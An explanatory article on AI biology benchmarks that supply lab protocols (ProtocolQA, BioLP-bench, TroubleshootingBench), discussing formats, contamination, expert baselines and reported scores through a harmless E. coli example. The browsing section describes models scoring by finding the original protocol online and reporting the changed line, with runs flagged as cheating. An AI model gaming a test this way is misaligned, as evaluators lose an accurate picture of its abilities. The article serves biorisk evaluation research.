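# Supplied protocols in tests of AI wet-lab assistance

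## What a laboratory protocol is and what a test can leave for the model to find

A supplied-protocol test measures how well an AI model handles practical biology. The tester gives the model a written laboratory procedure, in the prompt or as an attached file, and the model has to find a mistake in it, explain a failed result or fill a gap. AI developers use such tests, among others, to judge whether a model could help someone carry out dangerous biological work. In two well-known examples, ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench, the model has to find errors placed in a protocol.

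Outside a test, a person who wants to run an experiment has to find written instructions, choose between competing versions and assemble the pieces into a usable procedure. That work is the acquisition step. The term covers only documents, since obtaining organisms, chemicals and equipment is a separate problem. How much a test loses by omitting this step depends on what a protocol is and how easily people can get one.

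### What a protocol contains

A protocol is a written step-by-step laboratory procedure with its reagents, quantities, times and temperatures. Scientists sometimes use "method" and "protocol" interchangeably, but FEBS Network's *A good protocol can save hours in the lab* separates them: a method is the approach to a research question, and a protocol is the sequence of steps that produces results with that approach. (Clinical trials also have protocols, which describe how a trial will run and how it will protect its subjects. Those are a different kind of document.)

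The fullest list of what belongs in a laboratory protocol is the 17-element checklist in *A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences* (Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho, 2018), based on an analysis of 530 published and unpublished protocols. Some elements are bibliographic, such as the version number and the provenance (the earlier protocol from which this one is derived). Others describe the purpose and limits of the procedure, the organism, the equipment, the reagents and the recipes for solutions. The last element is the procedure itself: numbered steps with timings, critical steps, safe pause points and troubleshooting.

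Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed and how to correct it. In a written protocol, troubleshooting advice usually takes the form of a list of common problems, likely causes and fixes. Few protocols include any. Giraldo and colleagues examined a small subset of protocols and found troubleshooting advice in 8% of those from one journal and 14% of those from another, which was one protocol in each case. More than 80% of the researchers they surveyed considered such advice relevant. A model that troubleshoots well may therefore give readers something their protocol lacks.

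Heat-shock transformation is a convenient example because it is harmless and molecular biologists do it routinely. It gets a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, into *E. coli* bacteria, which then copy it as they multiply. *Transformation of plasmids into a bacterial host* describes the *E. coli* strains engineered for this purpose as non-pathogenic. New England Biolabs' *High Efficiency Transformation Protocol (C2987H/C2987I)*, the supplier's instructions for one of its strains, has ten steps. The user thaws the cells on ice, adds the DNA, waits 30 minutes, warms the tube to exactly 42°C for exactly 30 seconds, returns it to ice, lets the cells recover for an hour in a nutrient medium and spreads them on plates. The plates contain an antibiotic, and the plasmid carries a gene for resisting it, so only bacteria that took up the plasmid grow into colonies.

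### Where people find protocols

Researchers most often take their procedures from the methods sections of published articles, according to NC3Rs' *DRIVER recommendations*, a set of guidelines for laboratory experiments. They also commonly use protocol repositories, manufacturers' instructions for kits and equipment, and their laboratory's internal documents. Authors also put extended methods in supplementary files, which NC3Rs considers better than leaving the details out, though these files are often hard to access and search.

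Methods sections are the most common source of protocols, but a poor one. In *A survey of researchers' methods sharing practices and priorities* (LaFlamme, Harney and Hrynaszkiewicz, 2024), only 32% of respondents in biology and the life sciences agreed that methods sections in their field usually hold enough information to reproduce the results. This is partly because the sections are brief, and partly because they often say a technique was "performed as described before" and cite an older paper. Polychronidou (2018), in *Structured Methods for reproducible science*, complained that readers who follow these citations often arrive at a paper from decades ago and sometimes never find a usable description. *Reproducibility2020* adds that a study may cite an established protocol but use a modified version without noting the changes. The cited paper may also be behind a paywall, so *Shortcut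 citations in the methods section* urges publishers to make methods papers free to read.

Much of the missing detail stays with the people who worked it out. Teytelman, Stoliartchouk and colleagues (2016), in *Protocols.io*, described know-how that stays inside the group that developed a technique because it is too fine-grained for a journal article. They had an interest in presenting this as a problem because they were introducing their own solution, an online platform where scientists post and discuss full protocols, but the survey by LaFlamme and colleagues is consistent with their account. Of 997 active researchers, 23% had shared no methods outside their own group in the previous five years in more detail than their articles gave. Most commonly, researchers had shared methods privately on request (56%), while 33% had shared them publicly. The survey team recruited partly among protocols.io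 users, so the true rate of public sharing is probably lower.

Many protocols are nonetheless public, and they are getting easier to search. *Springer Nature helps streamline researcher workflows and boost open sharing* (2025), a press release from the company that runs protocols.io, reports more than 23,000 public protocols on the platform and announces AI features for searching them, drafting new ones and suggesting fixes for common problems. On such a platform, finding a protocol and getting an AI model's help with it start to become a single step.

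For a routine procedure, choosing among protocols is harder than finding one. The supplier's instructions give 30 seconds for the heat shock. *Bacterial Transformation*, a guide from the plasmid repository Addgene, gives 30 to 60 seconds, with 45 usually ideal. Among laboratories' own sheets, Pioli's *Transformation of DH5a Escherichia coli Bacteria Cells* gives 45 seconds and the University of Colorado's *Transformation of E. coli* gives two minutes. All of these times may be correct, because the right time depends on the cells, the volume and the tube. One New England Biolabs strain is an exception that requires exactly 10 seconds, according to the company's *Chemical Transformation Tips*.

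A poor choice of version here need not ruin the experiment. New England Biolabs' *What is the optimal heat shock time for this strain* reports that heating the cells for 80 seconds instead of 30 reduces transformation efficiency by roughly 60%. The user would get fewer colonies, but still enough for many everyday purposes. Other procedures may tolerate much less error, and the choice of version would matter more in those.

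### From intention to result

Getting a laboratory result takes six stages. The table illustrates each stage with the heat-shock example and shows who does it in a typical supplied-protocol test.

| Stage | In a heat-shock transformation | In a supplied-protocol test |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a goal | Decide to copy a plasmid in *E. coli* | The test writer does this |
| Find a protocol (the acquisition step) | Search for instructions, compare versions, assemble the pieces | The test writer does this |
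| Adapt it to the materials at hand | Set the heat-shock time for this strain and tube | Usually the test writer does this |
| Carry it out | Pipette, time, heat, plate | Nobody does this |
| Interpret failure | Work out why no colonies grew | The model does this, from a written description |
| Correct it | Switch to plates with the matching antibiotic | The model does this, in words |

The test therefore covers the last two stages, and only on paper. It also makes them more clear-cut than they are at the bench. Specialists wrote the protocol questions in *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a large set of biology research tasks. Each specialist took a protocol and introduced an error, such as a changed incubation temperature, that would cause an unambiguous negative result, then described a hypothetical failure and asked for an error that would explain it. An added instruction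 limits the answer to a single important error.

A model in that position knows that the text contains an error and that one answer is enough. A person looking at empty plates knows neither, because the fault may lie in the text, a bad batch of cells or the person's own technique, and it takes more evidence to narrow it down. Pioli's sheet includes two extra tubes for this purpose, one with no DNA and one with a plasmid known to work. If the known plasmid yields colonies and the new DNA does not, the cells and the heat shock are probably fine. The need for such controls also limits which errors a test writer can use. Lengthening the heat shock to 80 seconds would make a poor test question, since the procedure would still partly work. A good question could have the cells plated on the wrong antibiotic, which is the first thing Addgene tells users to check when they get no colonies.

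Some tests do more than change a single value. *LabCompiler* (2026) sorts deliberate damage to protocols into four types: replacing a parameter or reagent, deleting a critical step, making two distant steps inconsistent (preparing reagents for one number of samples and later using another), and replacing an exact instruction with a vague one. The model gets no list of possible corrections and has to repair the protocol without changing the sound parts, which is closer to what a reader of a bad methods section faces. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) covers adaptation, with tasks built from changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments. Both benchmarks still give the model a starting document, so it does not have to find one.

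A written test cannot assess the ability to carry out the procedure. Much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down.

### Five supply conditions

Tests differ in how much of the acquisition step they leave to the model. Five conditions cover the range, here again with the harmless *E. coli* procedure:

1. Printed in the prompt: the question contains all ten steps, one of them altered, and asks why no colonies grew.
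2. Given as a file: the model receives the supplier's manual as a PDF and has to locate the faulty step in it.
3. Online but not given: the question names the strain, and the model has to find the supplier's heat-shock time on the web.
4. Unpublished: the question rests on a laboratory's private transformation sheet, which no search engine can reach.
5. Not given, so that the model must write it: the question asks for a complete procedure for getting a plasmid into the strain.

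*LABBench2* varies how much it leaves for the model to find. Its questions about DNA sequences can come with the sequence in the prompt, with the sequence in a file, or without the sequence, so that the model has to retrieve it. Questions about scientific figures can likewise come with just the image, with the full paper, or with neither. Its protocol questions always supply the altered protocol, sometimes inside a PDF, because that version exists only in the test. A model that searches online will find the original, and comparing the two gives away the answer. Testing whether a model can retrieve a protocol requires a different sort of question, whose answer depends on finding the right document.

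Unpublished protocols deal with that leak. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test called TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists with doctorates transcribed procedures they had used themselves. Anyone who had adapted a published protocol had to alter at least several steps significantly. This guards against contamination, where a model has already seen the answer or can look it up. It doesn't restore the acquisition step, because the test writer has to supply the text if no copy exists online.

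Writing the protocol from scratch is, in theory, the most demanding condition. In one *LABBench2* task, the model designs a whole molecular cloning procedure, including the reagents and every step, and software checks the design by simulation. A model can succeed at this without finding any document, so a person with a capable enough model might skip the search for a protocol.

### Proxy tasks, expert baselines and uplift

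Most of these tests use ordinary biology. A proxy task is a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one, on the theory that the underlying skills carry over. Using one lets a developer publish the questions, hire ordinary biologists to check them and run a laboratory trial without creating the hazard that the test is supposed to measure, but it is uncertain how well the skills carry over. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) warn that even a hands-on trial may overestimate the danger if its proxy task is too simple, or if it provides infrastructure that a malicious actor would have to obtain. It may also underestimate the danger, because trials are short and real actors may be more persistent.

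A score on a proxy task means little by itself, so developers compare it with an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same questions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment of a single model, uses one for its virology questions. OpenAI compares models with the 80th percentile of human scores on TroubleshootingBench, which is a stricter standard than the average expert score.

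A human baseline depends on how much effort the participants make. In *LAB-Bench*, the predecessor of *LABBench2*, human participants could use any tools they had except AI chatbots, while the models worked without tools (Rodriques, 2024). Rodriques also acknowledged that the hardest questions took so long that participants often did not find them worth answering, which may have pushed the human score below what trained molecular biologists could do. Every supplied-protocol test has a more basic limit, because the specialists receive the protocol too. The comparison therefore shows who reads the protocol better, but not who could have found it.

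Risk depends on uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, normally including the internet. Anthropic's uplift trial for its model Claude Opus 4, as Ho and Berg describe it, expressed the gain as a multiple of performance with the internet alone. A model that finds a good protocol adds almost nothing if a search engine finds the same one in minutes, but it adds a great deal if the search would have taken weeks or failed. A supplied-protocol test cannot distinguish these cases because it has no comparison group.

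### Does supplying the protocol overstate the help?

When a test supplies the protocol, the test writer has already chosen a procedure that works, made sure it is complete and matched it to the question. Each of those choices takes expertise that a novice lacks. Someone who cannot tell a usable protocol from an unusable one may never reach the point where good troubleshooting would help. If so, a high score shows that the model can solve a problem that many real actors would not get far enough to face.

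The opposing argument is that protocols are public, so supplying one to the model gives it only what anyone with a web browser could find. Ho and Berg assume this easy access when they criticize ProtocolQA. They point out that a threat actor can get the correct public protocol, so it is unclear what a test of spotting planted errors measures. This is an objection to planting errors, and if anything it supports supplying the protocol. It also doesn't rule out testing troubleshooting in general, since someone with a perfect protocol can still botch the experiment and want to know why. It is still an open question whether planted errors resemble the ones people make.

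Supplying the protocol can also make a test understate how much a model helps. If the finished protocol is already in the prompt, the test doesn't measure how well the model searches the literature, reconciles four different heat-shock times or fills in what a methods section left out. The test could therefore overstate or understate the same model's help.

Which effect dominates depends on the procedure. Getting a protocol for heat-shock transformation is almost trivial, because several complete versions are free online and most would work. When the crucial details are recorded only in one group's notebooks, supplying them removes a real obstacle. The surveys of scientists show that both situations are common in ordinary research, but they cover people trying in good faith to reproduce each other's results, so they provide little evidence about whether a lack of documents limits real actors.

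## ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench: finding errors placed in a printed protocol

ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench both give a model a common laboratory protocol with a deliberately inserted error that would make the experiment fail, and score the model on finding the error. ProtocolQA has the model choose from a list of fixes, while BioLP-bench has it write its own answer. Developers have reported the two together as measures of troubleshooting, but models with nearly equal scores on ProtocolQA have had very different scores on BioLP-bench.

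### What each test contains

ProtocolQA is one of eight categories in LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions that the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024. The questions are about repairing protocols, although FutureHouse described the category as designing them. The question writer changes or omits a step in a published protocol. The model reads the flawed version and a description of the bad result, then picks the best fix from a list.

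The test has only 82 questions, according to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, so each question is worth 1.2 percentage points. If the questions are a random sample of possible troubleshooting problems, a score of 79% has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.79 × 0.21 / 82), or about nine points either way. A difference of two or three points between two models, or between a model and human experts, therefore means very little.

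FutureHouse designed ProtocolQA to test whether models could do ordinary research tasks, but safety reports now use it for a different purpose. Ho and Berg point out that FutureHouse did not design LAB-Bench to measure dangerous capabilities, and they judge its questions more artificial and easier than those of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology.

Igor Ivanov published BioLP-bench as a preprint in 2024. It covers 11 techniques, including PCR (copying a stretch of DNA), ELISA (detecting a protein with antibodies) and DNA sequencing. Each protocol contains one error that would make the experiment fail, along with changes to the text that don't affect the result. The model has to identify the fatal error in its own words, and a second AI model grades the answer against a reference.

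The harmless changes in BioLP-bench stop a model from scoring well by flagging whatever looks unusual. They also make it less useful to compare the altered text with the original, a shortcut that other tests prevent by blocking websites or using unpublished protocols. A model that remembers the published protocol can solve a ProtocolQA item by noticing the one step that differs, but in BioLP-bench it would find several differences and still have to work out which one matters.

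### One item in both formats

The heat-shock transformation of *E. coli* illustrates how the formats differ. In the invented item below, the error raises the heat-shock temperature from 42°C to 72°C. Briefly warming the bacteria to 42°C helps them take up the plasmid, but most of them die at 72°C, which is roughly the temperature dairies use to pasteurise milk.

| | ProtocolQA format | BioLP-bench format |
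|---|---|---|
| Original step | Warm the tube at 42°C for 30 seconds | Warm the tube at 42°C for 30 seconds |
| Inserted error | Warm the tube at 72°C for 30 seconds | Warm the tube at 72°C for 30 seconds |
| Harmless change | None | Let the cells recover for 70 minutes instead of 60 |
| Result described | No colonies on any plate, even one without antibiotic | None |
| Question | Which change to the protocol would fix this? | Which mistake would make this experiment fail? |
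| Possible answers | (A) Warm the tube at 42°C. (B) Let the cells recover for two hours. (C) Use twice as much plasmid. (D) Use half as much antibiotic. | Free text |
| Grading | A is correct | A second model checks whether the answer identifies the heat-shock temperature |

In the ProtocolQA format, the most useful clue is the plate without antibiotic. Bacteria should grow there whether or not they have taken up the plasmid, so an empty plate suggests that the cells are dead. More plasmid, less antibiotic or a longer recovery would not revive them. That leaves A, and a model could choose it by elimination without noticing anything odd about 72°C. The options also narrow the search from the whole procedure to four places.

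In the BioLP-bench format, the model has to check every step without empty plates as a clue or a list of answers to choose from. It has to identify 72°C as far too hot and treat ten extra minutes of recovery as harmless. If it names the recovery time as the error, it gets no credit, even though that step does differ from the original.

The ProtocolQA item is simple to grade because the only correct answer is A. Grading the BioLP-bench item requires judgment. One answer might mention "a problem with the heat shock" but leave out the temperature. Another might list five suspicious steps, with the heat shock fourth. A lenient grader would accept both answers and a strict one would reject both, so two testers using different grading models could report different scores for identical answers.

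Writing the harmless changes also takes judgement, because a good item needs one change that certainly ruins the experiment and others that certainly don't. Lengthening the heat shock to 80 seconds, for instance, is neither fatal nor harmless, so a specialist could reasonably dispute a reference answer that treated it as either.

### Early scores and the people behind the baselines

The first comparisons with human experts made the two tests look consistent, because o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored about the same as the experts on both. On ProtocolQA, the experts scored 79% and o1-preview scored 81%. Both scored much lower on BioLP-bench, where the experts got 38% and o1-preview got 36%.

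However, LAB-Bench used scientists with doctorates as its experts, while BioLP-bench used graduate students because funding was limited. It is also unclear whether the two groups had similar amounts of time. A model that scores above 38% on BioLP-bench has therefore outperformed a group of graduate students, and experienced specialists might have scored higher.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* cites both tests as further evidence that models can help with practical laboratory problems. It gives a ProtocolQA score of 78% for o3, a later OpenAI model, compared with an expert average of 79%. The article discloses that one of its authors advised on BioLP-bench.

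Justen's 2025 comparison, the broadest from this period, covers 27 models from about three years on eight biology benchmarks. The best ProtocolQA score more than doubled over that time. Without tools, the best models passed the expert baseline on three of the eight benchmarks, but ProtocolQA was not one of them. This does not necessarily conflict with o1-preview's 81%, because its two-point lead over the experts is well within the margin of error, and different prompts or settings could easily remove it. Justen did not include BioLP-bench, so his comparison cannot show whether progress on one test carried over to the other.

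### Later scores

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has published scores on both tests. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the version of Grok 4 for software developers scored 47% on BioLP-bench and the version on the company's website scored 44%, compared with 38.4% for human experts. The company called this "superhuman" performance at identifying problems in protocols. That is a generous description of a nine-point lead over graduate students.

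Three months later, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported that the new model scored 37% on BioLP-bench, ten points below Grok 4, and 79% on ProtocolQA, three points above Grok 4 and the same as the experts. The card does not explain the lower BioLP-bench score. It acknowledges that the existing human baselines probably underestimate specialists with experience of the particular topic, which qualifies the earlier claim. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) again reports 79% on ProtocolQA and no longer includes BioLP-bench.

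Meta's comparison, dated May 2026, covers four open models, which anyone can download and run. On BioLP-bench, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 25.0%, Meta's Code World Model 17.7%, its Llama 4 Maverick 15.9% and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder 12.5%, each with a margin of error of two to three points. Meta found that all four scored below the human baseline on both BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA. The models date from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about the best open models available now.

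The most recent xAI scores come from an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, in which the model has to identify the most important mistake in a protocol. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports 87.0%, and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 79.6%. These percentages match 94 and 86 correct answers out of 108, so the decline may amount to eight questions, which is too few to show that Grok 4.6 is worse at troubleshooting.

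The table collects the scores for models and people. A dash means that none of the sources discussed here gives a score.

| | ProtocolQA, multiple choice | ProtocolQA, open-ended | BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 79% | 54% (80th percentile, OpenAI's version) | 38% (graduate students) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original version | 48% | – | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | – | 17% |
| o1-preview | 81% | – | 36% |
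| o3 | 78% | – | – |
| Qwen3-Coder | Below experts | – | 12.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Below experts | – | 15.9% |
| Code World Model | Below experts | – | 17.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Below experts | – | 25.0% |
| Grok 4 | 76% | – | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 79% | – | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 79% | – | – |
| Grok 4.5 | – | 87.0% | – |
| Grok 4.6 | – | 79.6% | – |

### What happens without the answer options

OpenAI made its open-ended version of ProtocolQA by removing the answer options, so the model has to write the fix itself. In the heat-shock example, the model would still read about the empty plates, but it would have to identify the temperature as the cause without seeing it on a list. OpenAI included this version in its biology evaluations of GPT-5.2, and *GPT-5.5 Instant*, its safety report for a later model, also includes it.

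The open-ended version is much harder for people. OpenAI's expert baseline on it is 54%, which is the 80th-percentile score among the specialists who took it. LAB-Bench's 79% is an average, so the typical specialist's score probably fell by more than the 25-point difference.

Lucky guesses account for only a small part of the fall. Suppose each question has four options and people guess at random when they don't know the answer. If they know a share *k* of the answers, their expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 79% then implies that *k* is 72%, so removing lucky guesses would lower the score by seven points. Some of the rest may occur because multiple choice lets people recognise a good fix that they would not have thought of, or rule out bad ones, as in the heat-shock item. The open-ended grading may also be stricter, and OpenAI's specialists were not the people who took the original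 test, so some of the fall may be unrelated to the format.

It is harder to say how much the options help models, because xAI changed formats between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5, and none of its models has a published score on both versions. Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% without options, higher than Grok 4.20's 79% with them. Newer models evidently don't need the options, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the format from general improvement in the models.

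The closest thing to a comparison of multiple-choice and open-ended formats within one model is xAI's combined score on multiple-choice LAB-Bench questions about protocols, DNA sequences and cloning. Grok 4.6 scored higher than Grok 4.5 on that set (80.7% to 71.1%) but lower on open-ended ProtocolQA. This is only a hint that the two formats can rank models differently, because the combined set also covers other skills.

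The gap between Grok 4.5's 87.0% and OpenAI's 54% for specialists is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't establish that the model is far better than specialists. xAI gives no expert baseline for its version and describes the task as part of LAB-Bench, without mentioning OpenAI's version. The two companies may use different questions, instructions or grading rules. A fair comparison would have people and models answer the same questions under the same grader.

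### Do the two tests measure the same skill?

Ivanov raised the problem himself in an online discussion of biological evaluations. He wrote that two models can have similar ProtocolQA scores while one gets twice as many BioLP-bench questions right as the other. He concluded that the tests might not measure what their makers think they do, and said that nobody knew what caused the difference.

Another participant replied that BioLP-bench might be about twice as hard. Human experts and o1-preview both scored roughly twice as high on ProtocolQA, as one would expect if the tests measured the same skill at different difficulties. The participant would have been more troubled by a model that matched human experts on one test but not the other. Ivanov agreed that the o1-preview results were consistent and offered a different example. Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA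 and 7.1% on BioLP-bench, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 53% and 17%.

To estimate roughly how far difficulty alone could explain this, suppose that a harder test divides every model's odds of a right answer (right answers per wrong answer) by the same number. On ProtocolQA, GPT-4o's odds were 53/47, or 1.13, and Claude's were 48/52, or 0.92, so GPT-4o's were 1.22 times as high. On BioLP-bench, GPT-4o's odds were 17/83, or about 0.20. Dividing that by 1.22 gives Claude predicted odds of about 0.17, which is a score of about 14%, twice what it got.

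However, the prediction depends heavily on the five-point gap on ProtocolQA, and with 82 questions that gap has a margin of error of about 15 points. If GPT-4o's true lead were 20 points, the same calculation would predict about 8% for Claude, close to its actual 7.1%. Ivanov's example is consistent with his worry, but a harder test and some bad luck could also explain it.

Meta's data contain a stronger case, although Meta does not present them that way. Its report includes another multiple-choice test with supplied protocols, the BioProtocol Proxy, whose 400 questions ask models to predict the next step, correct the order of steps or identify a missing one. Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b effectively tied on it, with 51.0% and 50.3%. On BioLP-bench, gpt-oss-120b scored 25.0%, twice Qwen3-Coder's 12.5%. If BioLP-bench differed from the multiple-choice test only in being harder, Qwen3-Coder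 should have scored about 25% too. Even if gpt-oss-120b's true lead on the multiple-choice test were as large as the margins of error allow, the prediction for Qwen3-Coder would only drop to about 21%.

So at least one pair of models shows a twofold difference that difficulty or chance can't easily explain. The multiple-choice test here is not ProtocolQA, and its questions about the order of steps may require other abilities. Meta also set gpt-oss-120b to a high level of reasoning before answering, while its settings for Qwen3-Coder list no reasoning level. Extra reasoning might help more with checking a long protocol step by step than with comparing a few options. That would explain the pattern, but Meta did not test it.

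Grok 4 comes close to the case that would have troubled Ivanov's critic. Justen's method of comparing models with experts makes this easier to see. It divides a model's lead over the experts by the distance between the experts and a perfect score:

(model accuracy − expert accuracy) / (1 − expert accuracy)

An expert-level model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Grok 4 scores −0.14 on ProtocolQA and +0.15 on BioLP-bench, so it is slightly worse than the experts on the first and clearly better on the second. Grok 4.1 scores almost exactly 0 on both. But Grok 4's shortfall on ProtocolQA is only three points, and the experts it beat on BioLP-bench were graduate students. If BioLP-bench had used specialists with doctorates and they had scored 47%, the mismatch between the two tests would almost disappear.

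Ivanov's worry looks justified, though the evidence does not show which feature of the tests is responsible. BioLP-bench differs from multiple-choice ProtocolQA in at least four ways. It has no answer options, describes no failed result, includes harmless changes and uses a model to grade. Open-ended ProtocolQA also has free-text answers, but it still describes the failure and has no harmless changes. The expert scores of 79%, 54% and 38% suggest that removing the answer options accounts for much of the extra difficulty, though they came from three different groups of people.

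A direct test would use the same protocols and errors and vary one feature at a time. The heat-shock item, for instance, could appear with and without its four options, and with and without the harmless change to a longer recovery time. If the ranking of models shifted only when the harmless change was included, the models would differ in their ability to tell serious faults from trivial ones. If the ranking shifted when the options were removed, the multiple-choice format would be obscuring differences between models.

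### The skills each format covers

The three formats test overlapping parts of troubleshooting, as the table shows.

| Skill | ProtocolQA, multiple choice | ProtocolQA, open-ended | BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason from a failed result back to its cause | Yes | Yes | No |
| Find the faulty step without a shortlist | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tell a fatal error from a harmless difference | Partly | Partly | Yes |
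| Write the correction | No, only recognise it | Yes | Yes |
| Find a protocol or choose between versions | No | No | No |
| Decide whether the protocol is at fault at all | No | No | No |

Of these skills, telling fatal errors from harmless differences is most closely related to the acquisition step. Someone comparing versions of a protocol faces much the same problem as a model reading a BioLP-bench item. If one version says 30 seconds and another says two minutes, the reader has to know whether the difference matters. A model that does well on BioLP-bench might therefore help a person choose between protocols, although BioLP-bench doesn't test this directly. This evidence is indirect because choosing between complete protocols also requires judging which source to trust and which version suits the available materials.

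ProtocolQA's omitted steps also resemble a practical problem. Published methods sections often leave out details, so anyone working from one benefits from noticing a missing step. A changed temperature is a less natural problem because, as Ho and Berg point out, real actors can look up the correct version. Meta and xAI report only an overall score for ProtocolQA, so their results don't show whether models do better on changed steps or on missing ones.

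All three formats start from a protocol that worked before the question writer altered it. A person who assembles instructions from a brief methods section, an old citation and a forum post may end up with several faults, including parts that were never compatible, and fixing only the most serious one would not be enough. The tests also end after one answer, whereas a person at the bench can run a control, report back and ask again. In the heat-shock example, the ProtocolQA format includes the result of the most informative control, the plate without antibiotic, so the model does not have to think of running it.

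## Tests with unpublished protocols and blocked websites

Removing the answer options makes a protocol question harder, but a model with a web browser may still look up the answer. The protocols in ProtocolQA are public, and most leading models can now search the web. In response, testers have either blocked the websites that host the protocols or written questions from material that has never been online.

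### How browsing gives away the answer

In the heat-shock item from the previous section, the inserted error raises the temperature from 42°C to 72°C. A model with a browser can solve it in four steps:

1. Pick out something distinctive in the altered protocol, such as the name of the bacterial strain.
2. Search for it and open the supplier's original instructions.
3. Compare the two texts line by line.
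4. Report the line that differs.

The model would get full credit for correcting the temperature to 42°C, even if it could not explain why 72°C ruins the experiment. The score would then measure skill at searching and comparing texts rather than troubleshooting.

When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on open-ended ProtocolQA, it removed a list of blocked websites from the model's search results. An automated classifier then flagged runs in which the model seemed to have cheated, and people reviewed every flagged run. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, lists protocols.io as one of the blocked sites.

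The early defences against contamination seem to have been incomplete. OpenAI first reported a score of 43% for a version of o3 that could browse and did not refuse questions. In its July 2025 safety report on ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse and carry out tasks online, OpenAI reported a lower score for the same version of o3, which it attributed to further decontamination. The median specialist had scored 42%, so the correction moved o3 from just above the median to below it.

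It is hard to decide which sites to block because the same protocol details appear on many of them. With protocols.io blocked, a model working on the heat-shock item could still find the 42°C temperature in Addgene's guide or a university's teaching sheet. Whether that should count as cheating is debatable, since a careful human adviser would check the usual temperature in the same way. Blocking more sites prevents more copying but also more legitimate research.

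Blocking a website also doesn't remove what a model learned from it in training. Developers train models on web text that probably includes many public protocols, so an answer may still draw on the page that the tester blocked. From the answer alone, a tester can't tell whether the model used ordinary expertise, such as the fact that heat shocks are usually done at 42°C, or memorized text from a particular document, which is contamination.

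### Would a real actor face the error?

Ho and Berg's objection that a threat actor can get the correct public protocol would apply even if the blocking worked perfectly. Blocking arguably makes the test less realistic, because the model can't use a document that the actor would have.

If the objection is right, it weakens the evidence from low ProtocolQA scores as well as high ones. A model that fails to notice the altered temperature of 72°C could still be useful to someone who starts from the supplier's sheet, because that person will never see the altered version. A low score would therefore be less reassuring.

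One possible reply is that people introduce errors when they adapt or carry out a correct protocol. They may set the water bath to the wrong temperature, or switch to a different strain without realising that it needs a different heat-shock time. Finding the original document doesn't solve either problem, because they already have it.

Mistakes can also come from the model. OpenAI asked seven experts with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity to each test ChatGPT agent for three to five hours. They found it gave incorrect details that could set back a semi-experienced actor by months. Anyone who takes instructions from such a model needs a way to catch its errors, and may have no correct original to check the instructions against.

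The reply shows that troubleshooting is worth testing, but it is a weaker defence of ProtocolQA in particular. OpenAI describes ProtocolQA's errors as egregious, whereas real mistakes are often subtle and often missing from the written record. If a faulty thermometer leaves the water bath at 72°C, the person will still have written 42°C in their notes, and a helper would have to suggest checking the thermometer. ProtocolQA's mistakes are in the text, so a model can find them by careful reading.

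### TroubleshootingBench

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from scientists' own unpublished protocols to reduce data contamination and include more realistic errors. The scientists, who had doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering, submitted more than 100 protocols. OpenAI kept 52 after experts checked the submissions.

The scientists wrote three questions for each protocol, 156 in total. Each question introduces an error someone might make while carrying out a step, describes the failed result and asks the model to identify and correct the problem in its own words. Many of the errors concern physical technique, such as how a person breaks up a tissue sample.

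In a comparable question about the heat-shock procedure, the user might mix the bacteria vigorously after adding the plasmid and then find very few colonies. Bacteria treated to take up DNA are fragile, so rough mixing kills many of them. A model can answer the question by knowing this, but not by looking for a number that differs from the supplier's.

For the human comparison, 12 other scientists with doctorates answered a smaller set of 52 questions, one for each protocol. OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score of 36.4%, or about 19 correct answers, as an indicative threshold when it assesses a model's biological risk. With only 12 people, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so a few individuals largely determine the threshold.

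Experienced scientists did surprisingly badly. The questions may be hard, and the experts may have had to answer outside their specialities, since the protocols cover four fields. Some reference answers may also depend on details of one laboratory's practice, so another specialist could give a sensible answer and get no credit. The independent review should have removed the worst of these.

The first results came out in August 2025. GPT-5's reasoning version scored highest, one percentage point ahead of o3. The set has 52 questions, each worth almost two percentage points, so the two models were effectively tied.

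According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 48.4%, 12 points above the expert threshold. Astra refused to answer some of the questions, as it did on other biology tests, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests that could have harmful uses. The 48.4% counts those refusals as wrong answers. Counting them as correct gives an upper bound of 63.5%. The difference implies that Astra refused about 15% of the questions. Excluding those questions, its score is about 57% (48.4/85).

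Astra is probably at least as good as a strong specialist at this test, but the size of its advantage is unclear. If Astra answered the 52-question set, as the models in the study by Wallace and colleagues did, a score of 48.4% has a margin of error of about 14 points. If it answered all 156 questions, the margin would be about eight points, but the human scores would come from a different set. The threshold is also uncertain because it comes from so few people.

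OpenAI says TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, the point at which a test stops distinguishing better models from worse ones, and is considering retiring it. A test can saturate at scores well below 100% if some of its reference answers are disputable.

### Public and private protocols compared

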